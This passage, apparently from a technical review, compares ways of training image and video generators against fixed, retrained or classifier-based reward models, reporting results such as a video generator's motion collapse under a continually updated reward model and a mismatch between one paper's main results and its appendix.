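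DPO did about as well as the retrained reward model without using a classifier. It treated every example as better than the generator's current picture for the same prompt. Using negatives from the current generator therefore seems to matter more than using a classifier. But DPO's assumption is wrong when the generator makes a picture better than the example, while a classifier can in principle give that picture a high score.

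Mao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore as the reward, and updated PickScore whenever the generator's pictures began to outscore Qwen-Image's. The final PickScore was almost the same as with a fixed reward (22.78 against 22.82), but experts preferred the image quality of the version trained with the updated reward 70% of the time. That version still had lower image quality than the original generator. The version trained with the DINOv2 classifier did not lose image quality, and experts preferred its aesthetics to the original's 72.4% of the time. *AdvDMD* (2026) applies the same approach to generators that make a picture in a few denoising steps.

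Retraining the reward model can also fail. Su, Han and colleagues trained the video generator Wan2.1 against a reward model that they updated continually. The share of clips with clear motion rose from 68% to 84–90%, then fell to 17–19%, leaving most videos nearly still. The reward model could barely separate the two kinds of clip and scored both at about 0.55. The generator's target score was 0.9, which it never reached, so every update pushed it further.

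Their remedy stops rewarding a clip once it scores as high as the good clip for the same prompt, and adds a term that keeps the two clips' features close. In their main results, this raised the average of six VBench quality measures from 81.4 for the original generator to 84.1. But the appendix lists every run, and none has those scores. The two runs of the full method there average 81.0 and 81.4. Motion stayed above 80% in both, so the remedy seems to prevent the collapse, but it may not have improved the videos overall.
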